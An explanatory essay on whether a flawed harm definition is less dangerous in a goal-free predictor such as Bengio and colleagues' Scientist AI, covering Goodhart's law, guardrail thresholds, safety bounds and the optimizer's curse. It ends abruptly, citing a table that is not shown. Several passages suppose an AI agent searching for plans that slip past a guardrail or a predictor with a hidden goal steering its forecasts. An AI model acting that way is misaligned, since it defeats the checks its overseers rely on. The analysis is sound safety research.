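# Whether value misspecification is less dangerous when no optimizer exploits it

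## The claim and the ideas behind it

An AI system that screens plans or answers for harm needs a definition of harm, and any definition people can write down will be partly wrong. *Value misspecification* is the gap between what people care about and the definition, score or question a system is given to represent it. Most writing on AI safety treats this gap as a grave problem, because an AI system that pursues a goal will tend to find whatever its definition leaves out. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues consider the gap less dangerous in a predictor that has no goals and only estimates how likely things are. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), they write that their harm definition "does not need to be perfect". Others reply that the predictor's users and their AI agents will search for what the definition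 leaves out, even if the predictor doesn't.

Suppose a company wants to change how it cleans metal parts. It has a predictor, and its safety staff have defined harm as any death the change causes within a year. They chose deaths because deaths are easy to count, and a year because nobody wanted to wait longer for the data. The definition leaves out slower injury, such as kidney damage that appears after five years. Deaths within a year are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the staff want to prevent.

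Suppose an engineer who has never seen the definition draws up a single plan. Someone asks the predictor how likely the plan is to cause harm and gets an answer of 0.1 percent, which may be correct under the definition. If one in fifty such plans would slowly injure the workers, the company runs a risk of about one in fifty. The check hasn't helped, but apart from giving false confidence, it leaves the company no worse off than having no check.

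Now suppose a manager collects 200 plans and adopts the one with the best score. About four of the 200 would cause the slow injury. The manager's risk of adopting one of those depends on how slow injury correlates with the score. If the two are unrelated, the risk stays at one in fifty. But if the plans with the fewest early deaths tend to achieve this by replacing a fast poison with a slow one, the bad plans will rank near the top, and the manager's chance of picking one may be one in two or higher.

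Finally the company gives the job to an AI agent, with instructions to find the cheapest plan that passes the check. The agent drafts a plan, submits it, reads the result and revises, thousands of times. Ventilation costs money, and removing it ruins lungs over decades without killing anyone in the first year. A search for cheap plans that pass will therefore probably find one without ventilation, even if the agent has no ill will and knows nothing about lungs. Such a plan is a *loophole*, an option that the definition rates as acceptable although it is bad.

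The predictor and the error in its definition stayed the same throughout, but the *optimization pressure* changed. Optimization pressure is how strongly someone or something selects options for their score. The *optimizer* is whatever does the selecting, such as a training process, an AI agent, a person, or an institution. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly ties pressure to how aggressively a system searches against its evaluator, so two systems with the same evaluator can face different amounts of pressure. It also draws on earlier research for the finding that the gap between score and true quality widens with pressure, and that this is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimizer's intent.

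The milder view depends on keeping that pressure away. While excusing their imperfect definition, Bengio and colleagues grant that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their design, Scientist AI, is a *goal-free predictor*, meaning that training rewards it for fitting a fixed body of data and never for the effects of its answers. It can serve as a *guardrail* when ordinary program code compares the harm it predicts with a threshold, and blocks the action or withholds the answer if the prediction is too high.

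The company's predictor may well have had the information about the kidneys. If the manager had asked whether the solvent would injure anyone within twenty years, a good predictor would have given an accurate and alarming answer. *Question choice*, deciding what to ask and how to word it, happens outside the predictor. Writing a harm definition is a special case, in which the designers choose one question and the guardrail then applies it to every plan.

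Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that a score can differ numerically from human judgement on every option and still rank the options identically, for instance if it doubles the value people would give each one. They count a criterion as defective when people would reject at least one of its highest-scoring options. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use a narrower notion, goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture human intentions and the AI does harm by pursuing it. A system that pursues nothing avoids this problem almost by definition. The wider sense, in which a criterion can be misspecified whether or not anything pursues it, leaves open whether misspecification is less dangerous without an optimizer.

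### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, dates from 1997. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits it to Strathern.

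In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that Bengio also signed, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) apply Goodhart's law to harm. Harm is vague, they write, and people disagree about edge cases. A proxy for it may reliably match human judgement in normal situations but diverge from that judgement when used as an optimization target. They conclude that a safety specification may have to be highly accurate, especially if the AI system it governs is strong at optimizing or planning. The claim about goal-free predictors is the inverse, that a rougher definition is enough where nothing optimizes strongly. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their conclusion, because a rough definition could do plenty of damage for reasons unrelated to optimization.

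In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways the collapse can happen. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal *G* but can act only on a metric *M*, so the regulator permits exactly those states of the world where *M* reaches some threshold *c*. A guardrail fits this description closely, with predicted safety as the metric. It is therefore a selector, though usually a weak one. A check that passes 98 plans in 100 selects much less strongly than a manager who keeps one in 200.

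In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random error. An option with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a lucky error, so its true value will predictably fall short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact metric, but in their simple model, where the error follows a bell curve, picking high scores still raises the true value on average. The effect requires only selection, so a manager who picks from the top of a ranking in good faith is enough of an optimizer to produce it.

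*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches options for which the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the metric was a simplification that fit only ordinary cases. Sometimes the world or the measuring instrument behaves differently in extreme conditions, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Among the company's past plans, few deaths may have gone with few injuries because every plan included ventilation, but the agent's drafts fall outside the range of those plans. Selection alone is again enough to cause the problem, though it has to be strong enough to reach unfamiliar options, and *Embedded Agency* warns that the change can come suddenly and with little warning.

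*Causal* Goodhart requires an optimizer that acts on the world rather than just choosing from a list. If the manager stations an ambulance at the factory gate, deaths within a year go down, but the workers still breathe the same air. The manager has intervened on a step between the exposure and the count. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that this can happen even if nobody has misunderstood anything, because the intervention itself breaks the link between them.

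*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second optimizer that has its own goals and knows or can guess the metric. For example, a solvent supplier who learns of the company's test might reformulate the product so that it kills after fourteen months. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* describes a case from French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails and the rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The bounty gave the catchers their motive, but Manheim and Garrabrant show that an outsider can exploit a metric without a bounty. The outsider can influence the part of the metric unrelated to the regulator's goal, and the regulator will then favor the options that suit the outsider.

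*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's regressional variant hardly resembles what Goodhart was talking about and that its adversarial variant is too broad to be of much use. It also objects, less confidently, to defining some variants by statistics and another by agents. But defining them this way helps when judging claims about predictors. "Exploiting" a definition, in the ordinary sense, describes the adversarial variant and perhaps some causal cases. The regressional and extremal variants can hurt people who aren't exploiting anything. If the predictor has no goals, there is one fewer possible adversary, but the manager's ranking doesn't change.

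### Three readings of "less dangerous"

The claim that a flawed definition is less dangerous without an optimizer can be about the average harm that gets past the definition across all the questions people ask. In the example, the engineer's single plan carried a risk of one in fifty and the manager's choice perhaps one in two, so the claim looks right on this reading. The total harm may still be large. If companies put a million unselected plans to the predictor and carry out those that pass, about 20,000 of them will slowly injure people.

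*Low-stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes when only average performance matters. It defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, because they can collect new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. If one decision can change the outcome by at most ρ, *k* decisions pass before retraining takes effect, and *T* decisions are made overall, the target is a total loss of order ρ*k*√*T* compared with a well-aligned system. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision would shrink as the number of decisions grows.

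The bound should worry anyone with an imperfect harm definition more than reassure them, because Christiano's argument for it starts from a perfect objective. He chose the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. However often the company retrained its predictor on deaths within a year, the predictor would never account for harm to the kidneys. Christiano adds that a low-stakes world can still deteriorate through a thousand small steps, none of which people understand.

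Recorded outcomes are evidence of how dangerous a wrong definition is on average. Cases where nobody gamed the definition give a baseline, and experiments that track the true result as the search grows stronger show the effect of optimization pressure. Mathematics also helps, because the answer depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes cases ranging from benign, where harder selection keeps helping, to strong, where it makes the true result worse.

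The claim may also be about the worst case. Ordinary use will seldom hit on the most damaging loophole in a misspecified objective, but a capable search may find it every time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that unless an astronomical number of bits go into specifying a proxy, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will bring about catastrophe, while an agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities can use an imperfect proxy and still improve on the status quo. This supports the worst-case reading fairly directly, although the result compares stronger agents with weaker ones, and a predictor without goals is not an agent.

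A clean record on everyday questions is very weak evidence here. Sienicki and Sienicki show that if a score is wrong by at most ε on every available option, an optimizer that relies on it loses at most 2ε compared with the best choice. Testing seldom establishes such a bound, because it covers only the options someone thought to test, and the error can be small on those but large on the options a search reaches. The company's definition, for example, is nearly right for every plan that includes ventilation. Evidence about the worst case therefore has to come from proofs that cover all options or from people who deliberately look for loopholes, and failing to find any is only limited evidence that none exist. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters, treats a safety claim as covering all foreseen states of a system and its environment, and holds that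 one can falsify such a claim but never establish it absolutely.

The remaining ambiguity is whether the comparison covers the predictor alone or also the people and programs that use it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare building an AI model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *Unsafe at any AUC* goes further and dismisses claims about a component's safety made without a context of use as "merely technical artifice". The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues more moderately that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment.

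Bengio and colleagues explicitly limit their 2026 argument to misalignment that arises in the predictor, excluding both human misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. A defender and a critic of the claim could thus agree on every fact about the cleaning plans, including that the predictor answered correctly and pursued no goal, and that the workers are ill.

Including users in the comparison does not settle it against the predictor, because an AI agent with its own goals would have users too. A fair comparison gives the same people either a goal-free predictor or a goal-directed system, with the same flawed definition of value in both cases. With the predictor, one fewer party is searching for ways to exploit the flaws. How much this reduces the danger depends on how hard the others search, which facts about the predictor's training cannot show. Evidence about that comes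 from observing what people do once a score decides something they care about, and from experiments in which AI agents optimize against a fixed scorer.

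## The argument that a goal-free predictor can tolerate a flawed harm definition

Bengio and colleagues published the fullest case for tolerating a rough definition in July 2026. They treat harm as a single event, *H*, which designers describe in ordinary language and which either happens or doesn't. For example, *H* could be the system acting in ways that make it harder for people to inspect, retrain or shut it down, or a single actor gaining more than a set amount of money, computing power or political influence. They regard choosing *H* as a very difficult normative decision that people have to make. They think they can leave open whether designers will choose well, because *H* affects only the guardrail and their own analysis of the system. Training never rewards the predictor for making *H* less likely, so it never rewards the predictor for exploiting flaws in the definition of *H*.

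### Why training does not look for the gaps

The argument would fail for an AI agent that the company from the earlier example trained by rewarding cheap cleaning plans and penalizing any plan that led to *H*, a death within a year. Each round of training would strengthen whatever produced cheap plans without early deaths, such as dropping the ventilation, and so push the agent toward the gap in *H*. The gap is useful to the agent because avoiding *H* would otherwise limit the reward it could get for cheap plans.

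The predictor is instead trained to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Training moves these estimates toward the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability obtained by updating a broad prior on a fixed body of data. The data separate measured facts from records that somebody claimed something, so the predictor learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it.

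Accuracy alone would not rule out hidden goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a Brazilian footballer who wants to forecast the World Cup accurately. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. To remove this incentive, Bengio and colleagues require *consequence invariance*: training must never reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor based on the effects of its answers, whether real or predicted. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, as well as choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how well their forecasts turned out after release. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call the resulting training signal myopic because it concerns only the accuracy of the present answer given the data at hand. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as it would anything else.

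A formal version of the argument uses symmetry. One can relabel the possible futures in any way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, for instance by exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabeled version alike, so that it can't favor one future over another that was equally likely at the outset. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this symmetry. They require it only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will make asymmetric errors that break it.

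Their worked example is a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast for "up" is between 25 and 75 percent, it becomes the true probability. A predictor that had acquired the goal of getting the number to 5 could forecast 75 percent whenever the number was below 5 and 25 percent whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because swapping up and down must also swap its forecasts. If it pushes the number up at 3, it must push it down equally at −3. It could still steer the number toward zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which they don't analyze.

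A gap in *H* is the set of futures in which something bad happens but *H* does not. To the extent that the symmetries hold, training that doesn't distinguish between equally likely futures can't teach the predictor to aim for that set. This is a good reason to expect that the predictor won't exploit a flawed definition on its own.

Besides affecting the guardrail and the analysis, *H* has some influence on training, because Bengio and colleagues require that a minimum share of training go to the questions the guardrail will ask, which are about *H*. Training scores answers by their closeness to the posterior, so overestimating harm counts against the predictor just as underestimating it does, and the predictor gains nothing by making *H* rare. But it may get more practice on the harms that designers named than on those they left out. A definition limited to deaths within a year might then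 make the company's predictor less accurate about kidneys as well.

*H* can also guide a choice after training, in the *scaffold*, the ordinary code that decides what to ask the predictor and what to do with its answers. If a forecast that a bank will fail would start a run on the bank, either a high or a low forecast might come true, and the scaffold has to pick one. The July paper allows the scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of *H*. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested that the choice could ignore consequences, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. The March suggestion looks safer if *H* is wrong, because picking the lowest predicted *H* optimizes against the definition, though only over a handful of candidates.

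### The guardrail's rule

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the predictor, *Q*, for two more probabilities: the chance of *H* if the answer goes out and the chance of *H* if it doesn't. It converts both into log-odds. (The log-odds, or logit, of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) It then withholds the answer if

logit *Q*(*H* if released) − logit *Q*(*H* if withheld) ≥ α,

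where α is a threshold that the designers set. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55 percent. It also puts at 30 percent the chance that telling the user so would cause an event the designers marked as harmful, and the scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

Most cases will be less dramatic. Suppose the predictor makes no mistakes, and the company asks whether a new solvent would clean its parts. If a favorable answer would raise the chance of a death within a year from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the difference in log-odds is about 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. With α at 0.7, which lets the odds roughly double, the guardrail withholds the answer. But if the solvent kills nobody within a year and instead damages the kidneys over five years, the chance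 of *H* is 1 in 10,000 with or without the answer. The difference is then 0, and the guardrail allows the answer.

Widening *H* is an obvious repair, but it can make the guardrail miss rare harms. Because the rule compares odds, the same rise in probability counts for more when an event is rare than when it is common. A rise from 30 to 40 percent increases the log-odds by only 0.44 and would pass. Suppose the company redefined harm as any injury on the site within five years, and the chance of that was already 30 percent. The two extra deaths in 10,000 would then raise the log-odds by about 0.001 at most, and the guardrail would release the answer it had blocked under the narrow definition. To cover many harms, designers would do better to run a separate check on each, but they can only write checks for harms that somebody has thought of.

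### What the safety bound covers

So far the predictor has answered honestly. The main theorem in the July paper deals with a different fear, that training might accidentally produce a predictor which understates harm in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers anything. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far each is from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. They then prove that, at every step of training,

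probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's parameters are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If no band began with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

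The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R_shell and C_bad are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. Testers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors within one narrow band, but a failed search wouldn't establish that claim. Consequence invariance is the reason for expecting C_bad to be small. Without a signal that points toward *H*, training could favor dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something training responds to, such as gradient size. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for such correlations among predictors with similar loss, which would make this part of the argument testable.

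R_shell should be small because serious harm takes coordination. The paper illustrates this with a mental-health chatbot whose replies go through the guardrail. *H* is severe psychological harm to a number of users who were healthy at the start. Such harm would probably require gradual influence over many turns, and the guardrail would have to allow each harmful turn. With 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, the predictor would have to make 10,000 misjudgments, all in the dangerous direction. If one predictor in 100 made any given misjudgment, and the misjudgments were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000.

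Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. A predictor's errors are unlikely to be independent. If one predictor in 100 had learned to treat warm, flattering replies as harmless, it could pass all 10,000 turns for that same reason, and the share of dangerous predictors would be closer to 1 in 100 than to the tiny figure above. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misreading in the direction of *H* would be dangerous, but they expect such misreadings to be rare because they would clash with paraphrases, implications and contradictions that training also checks. This is plausible for a crude misreading but less clear for a subtle one that affects few other statements.

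A flaw in *H* can let harm through even if the predictor never misjudges a turn. Suppose the designers defined severe harm as admission to a hospital, and the chatbot leaves its users isolated and dependent on it, but at home. A predictor could then apply *H* correctly to all 10,000 turns and pass every one of them, so the improbability of many errors coinciding would offer no protection.

Besides human misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor, the paper explicitly excludes adversarial queries, honest and uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computing power, data chosen to steer the posterior, and deployments in which several predictors interact. It also leaves open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the system and say that its owners will need to restrict access. For a public version,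 they would allow only factual questions and bar questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. They would also filter out queries likely to cause significant harm, which also requires a definition of harm.

### When the real harm differs from *H*

The July paper mentions that *H* could be wrong, but the theorem can't account for this because it defines danger by the same *H* that the guardrail screens for. The theorem therefore offers no protection against harms that *H* omits.

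Let *T* be the event that people actually care about, while the guardrail still screens for *H*. Assume the predictor is perfect, meaning every probability it gives equals the posterior. *T* consists of *H* plus a gap, which in the company's case is kidney damage without an early death. Suppose releasing an answer leaves the chance of *H* at 1 in 10,000 but raises the chance of the gap harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The guardrail computes a difference of 0 and releases the answer, even though the log-odds of *T* rise by about 3.9, more than five times the threshold of 0.7. Lowering α wouldn't help, since 0 is below any positive threshold. More data or computing power wouldn't help either, since the predictor already answers every query from the scaffold correctly.

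The predictor would also have been right about the kidneys if anyone had asked, but nothing in its training would lead it to mention them when the question is about deaths. LawZero concedes that its method does not produce "a saint", since the predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle but does not care about the principle.

The bound is no more useful when applied to *T*. Here a predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, with *H* still in the guardrail, raises the log-odds of *T* by more than A_safe. If enough answers like the one about the solvent are released, the honest predictor itself is dangerous by this standard. Predictors very close to it release nearly the same answers, so almost every predictor in the lowest band is also dangerous, and R_shell is close to 1. C_bad can't be less than 1, because it covers every step of training, including the start,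 when the share of dangerous predictors has not yet changed. The inequality remains true, but it shows only that a probability is no greater than about 1. Training doesn't help, because it moves the predictor toward the posterior, which releases these answers.

Bengio and colleagues come close to this point when they note that their argument also assumes that the honest predictor behind their guardrail stays within A_safe. They worry that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect on *H*. With *T* in place of *H*, the assumption can fail on a single answer. They also observe that no predictor counts as dangerous if the system's outputs can't influence *H* at all. If a company defined harm as the sun going out tomorrow, every predictor would therefore count as safe.

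The argument would work if we also assumed that no answer raises the log-odds of *T* by more than ε beyond the change it makes to the log-odds of *H*. Every answer that passed the guardrail would then raise the log-odds of *T* by less than α + ε. *H* could still be imperfect, in keeping with the spirit of the original claim, but it would have to be nearly right for every answer anyone will ask for. That is much more plausible for a few routine questions than for everything a determined user might think up.

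None of this undermines the claim about averages. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers would cause a harm that *H* covers, and another 20 would cause a harm that it misses. A guardrail that applies *H* perfectly stops the 100 and releases the 20, which would also have gone out without a guardrail. Their share of the released answers rises from 2 percent to 2.2 percent, but their number doesn't change. An agent that the company had trained to find cheap plans without triggering *H* might have produced hundreds of harmful answers that *H* misses. A gap in *H* therefore lets through harm that would have happened anyway when *H* is used in a predictor's guardrail, but the same gap in an agent's objective can cause harm that would not otherwise have happened. The predictor's advantage is real and doesn't depend on *H* being close to right, but it lasts only as long as the answers reaching the guardrail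 are a fair sample and nobody has selected them for their ability to pass it.

### Reading the definition in more than one way

The July paper offers a partial remedy for a badly worded *H*. Since designers write *H* in ordinary language, the predictor can treat its meaning as uncertain and give some weight to each reading. Bengio and colleagues ask for a predictor that never confidently excludes the reading the designers intended, unless the data strictly rule it out. If an answer would be harmful under a reading that remains possible, that reading raises the estimated harm, and the guardrail may withhold the answer. In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, they proposed a stricter rule for AI agents, which would block an action if its probability of violating the safety specification exceeded some threshold under any plausible reading.

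The two rules can give different results, for example if the company defines *H* as "serious harm to workers". On a narrow reading, this means early deaths, and releasing the answer about the solvent leaves the chance of *H* at 1 in 10,000. On a wide reading, it includes kidney damage, and releasing the answer raises the chance to 1 in 100. If the predictor gives the wide reading a weight of 5 percent, the averaged chance of *H* rises to about 6 in 10,000. The log-odds increase by about 1.8, and the guardrail withholds the answer. If the weight is 1 percent, the log-odds increase by just under 0.7, and the guardrail releases the answer. The 2025 rule ignores the weights, so it would block the answer in both cases, provided that somebody counted the wide reading as plausible and set the threshold below 1 in 100.

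Either rule deals with ambiguity much better than with omission. No competent reader finds kidney damage in the words "any death within a year", and a predictor that did so would be misreading them. Designers who rely on this remedy should therefore prefer a broad and somewhat vague *H* to a precise one, which reverses the usual advice about specifications. (It also makes the problem of common harms more pressing, because a broad *H* is more likely to have a high baseline.)

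A vague *H* also weakens the argument's assurance of accuracy. Bengio and colleagues guarantee accuracy, given enough data and computing power, only for claims that have a determinate truth value. For moral claims, they write that the system has no guarantee of converging on the truth, much as human scientists have none. Whether a worker dies within a year is determinate, but whether a 10 percent loss of kidney function is "serious harm" is partly a matter of judgement. Making *H* more precise therefore makes the answer more dependable, but may move the question further from the harm designers want to avoid. Designers could instead ask what most people in some group would judge to be serious harm, which is a factual question, but they would still have to choose the group and rely on its judgement being sound.

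Caution also has drawbacks. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) recommends that people not take an action when the AI isn't sure whether it is harmful. But nearly all advice about solvents, medicines or money is harmful on some reading, and owners would be tempted to switch off a guardrail that blocked it all. The rule in the July paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues note that settings where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis. A doctor waiting to hear whether two drugs interact is in such a setting.

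In the same talk, Bengio was asked how the predictor fits into a larger system. He answered that society should decide what is right and wrong, preferably democratically, and that designers will have to build agents that don't exploit weaknesses in the guardrail. He was referring to adversarial attacks on the predictor, which cause it to make errors. But an agent that can find such attacks could presumably also find gaps in *H*, and it could exploit those even if the predictor made no errors.

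### When an evaluator has to be robust

The tolerance for an imperfect *H* reflects a general view about when small errors become large. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues use Goodhart's law to argue that a more capable optimizer goes further past the point where a proxy diverges from its goal. A small ambiguity in people's safety instructions can thus grow in proportion to the computing power an AI devotes to its plans. They infer that misalignment becomes both more likely and more severe as capability rises. If that is correct, a small ambiguity should stay small when a system doesn't plan against the instructions.

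They compare the effect to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new cases. The comparison is apt, and it applies to predictors too, because training a predictor is itself a form of optimization. Its proxy is how well the predictor fits a fixed body of data, and training may well exploit quirks in that data. This could make the predictor inaccurate, but it would not put optimization pressure on *H*. A predictor can therefore suffer from Goodhart's law and still be harmless in the sense that the claim is about.

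The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a related argument in 2022 about AI systems that do have goals. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he considers the plan of writing an evaluation rule so good that a very capable AI can safely maximize the ratings it produces. He calls this robust grading and describes it as "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". His standard example is an AI meant to make diamonds. If its designers train it to seek plans that a grader rates as producing many diamonds, it will care about the rating and will take any plan that earns a high rating without producing the diamonds. Turner is 95 percent confident that such plans exist for the objectives people might write, because the space of possible plans is exponentially large, the AI searching it is extremely capable, and real tasks don't have crisp definitions.

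He also notes that researchers have failed to write a safe objective of this kind for human values, for making diamonds, or for duplicating a single strawberry. Since these goals differ so much in complexity, he takes this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the demand for robustness. He proposes instead an AI whose goal is the diamonds themselves. It would still evaluate its plans and sometimes make mistakes, as a person might pick the wrong restaurant out of three, but it would have no reason to pursue a plan that merely scored well on its own evaluation.

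Turner's reasoning supports the claim by Bengio and colleagues that an evaluator has to withstand a search only if something is searching for its approval. It gives less support to the rest of their design. Turner recommends an AI that has the right goals, whereas Scientist AI is an attempt to do without goals. He also objects to any system in which one part tries to get plans past another part that is trying not to be fooled. A predictor that only answers questions isn't such a system, but one that guards an untrusted agent comes close. The agent may not want a high safety rating for its own sake, but it needs an acceptable rating to get anything done, which gives it a reason to search for plans that meet the threshold.

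Dalrymple and colleagues emphasize accurate specifications because they want formal proofs that an AI system meets its specification, and such a proof is only as good as the specification. Bengio and colleagues described this in 2025 as a problem for the formal approach, since a foolproof specification might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviors. They proposed accepting less than complete certainty and pointed to aviation, where regulators keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours. Their rule about plausible readings was meant to make an imperfect specification tolerable. But aviation regulators have an advantage over AI designers, because everybody agrees on what a plane crash is and the only uncertainty is how often one will happen.

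The two positions are compatible as long as the predictor works alone. Once it guards an agent, that agent is an optimizer that can exploit errors in *H*, so the reasons for tolerating a rough *H* no longer apply, however honest the predictor is. People can also be the optimizer. A tax code pursues no goals, but people still exploit its loopholes. Bengio and colleagues used this kind of exploitation as an example in 2025, describing a corporation whose lawyers find legal ways to avoid tax.

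## Mathematical results on how damage grows with search

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the cleaning plans the company might consider is a loophole, and that loopholes always score better than honest plans. If the company adopts one plan at random, the chance that it is a loophole is 0.01 percent. If the company draws *N* plans independently and adopts the one with the best score, it adopts a loophole whenever at least one of the *N* plans is a loophole. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*N*, which is about 0.1 percent when *N* is 10, 9.5 percent when *N* is 1,000 and more than 99.99 percent when *N* is 100,000.

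Adopting a million unselected plans can injure about as many workers in total as adopting 1,000 heavily selected ones. If companies adopt a million plans without selecting among them, about 100 will be loopholes. Suppose the companies instead sort the same plans into 1,000 pools of 1,000 and adopt only the best plan from each pool. About 95 of the 1,000 adopted plans will be loopholes. Each adopted plan is then about 950 times as likely to be a loophole as before, but the number of loopholes carried out hardly changes, because selecting from a pool can't add loopholes to it.

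The formula above holds only for independent drafts. An AI agent that revises its drafts can do more damage with the same number of them. Suppose a plan has ten features with ten possible settings each, and it is harmful only if every feature has one particular setting. A random draft has a one in 10 billion chance of being harmful. But if each harmful setting improves the score on its own, an agent that changes one feature at a time and keeps whatever improves the score will find the harmful plan within 100 trials.

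The danger from search also depends on the loopholes scoring best. If they scored in the middle of the ranking, the best of 1,000 plans would almost never be a loophole, and harder selection would make the company safer. The theorems below differ mainly in how large they assume a score's errors can get and whether they assume those errors tend to occur in harmful plans.

### The optimizer's curse

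Even without loopholes, the top-ranked option tends to fall short of its score, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated this shortfall for estimates that are each right on average. If all the options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

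*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate has, on average, an estimate at least as high as its true value. Call that option the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value. Because the estimates are unbiased, this excess averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the winner.

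The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, it averages 0.54 and the chosen option is the best one 73 percent of the time, according to a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. Their original article had put the disappointment at 0.22. The disappointment also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, since an error common to all options does not affect their ranking. If the company's harm definition overlooked the same injury in every plan, the company could still identify the safest plan, even though it would overestimate how safe each one was.

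*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the person choosing isn't making bad decisions, only expecting too much from them. Suppose each plan's score is *V* + *X*, where the true value *V* and the error *X* are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of *N* scores averages √2 times the average highest of *N* standard normal draws. No exact formula exists for that second average, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several ways to compute it. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

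Because *V* and *X* have the same distribution, each makes up half of a high score on average. The winner's true value thus averages about 1.09 for the best of 10, 1.77 for the best of 100 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000, and its score overstates that value by the same amount on average. The company will be disappointed, but it is much better off than if it had picked at random. In this model, the best of *N* has a probability of only 1/(*N* + 1) of being worse than average, compared with 1/2 for a plan picked at random. Even if the errors had three times the standard deviation of the true values, the best of 1,000 would have an average true value of about 1.03. The gains slow down as the search grows, and searching a million plans instead of 1,000 raises the average true value only from 2.29 to about 3.44.

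Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior beliefs, which here means halving every score. This removes the exaggeration but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the company adopts the same plan with more realistic expectations. Ben-Haim asks where people would get the probabilities needed for this correction. A predictor that had reached the Bayesian posterior, as Bengio and colleagues intend, would already include it. Its predictions would still be right on average for the plans with the lowest predicted chance of *H*, provided that the person choosing those plans had no relevant information that the predictor lacked. This is an advantage over a crude scoring rule, but it covers only errors in estimating *H*, not the gap between *H* and the harm people care about.

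Adding rare loopholes to the model changes the outcome. In the last column of the table, one plan in 10,000 is a loophole that scores higher than every ordinary plan but has a true value of −10, ten standard deviations below the average plan.

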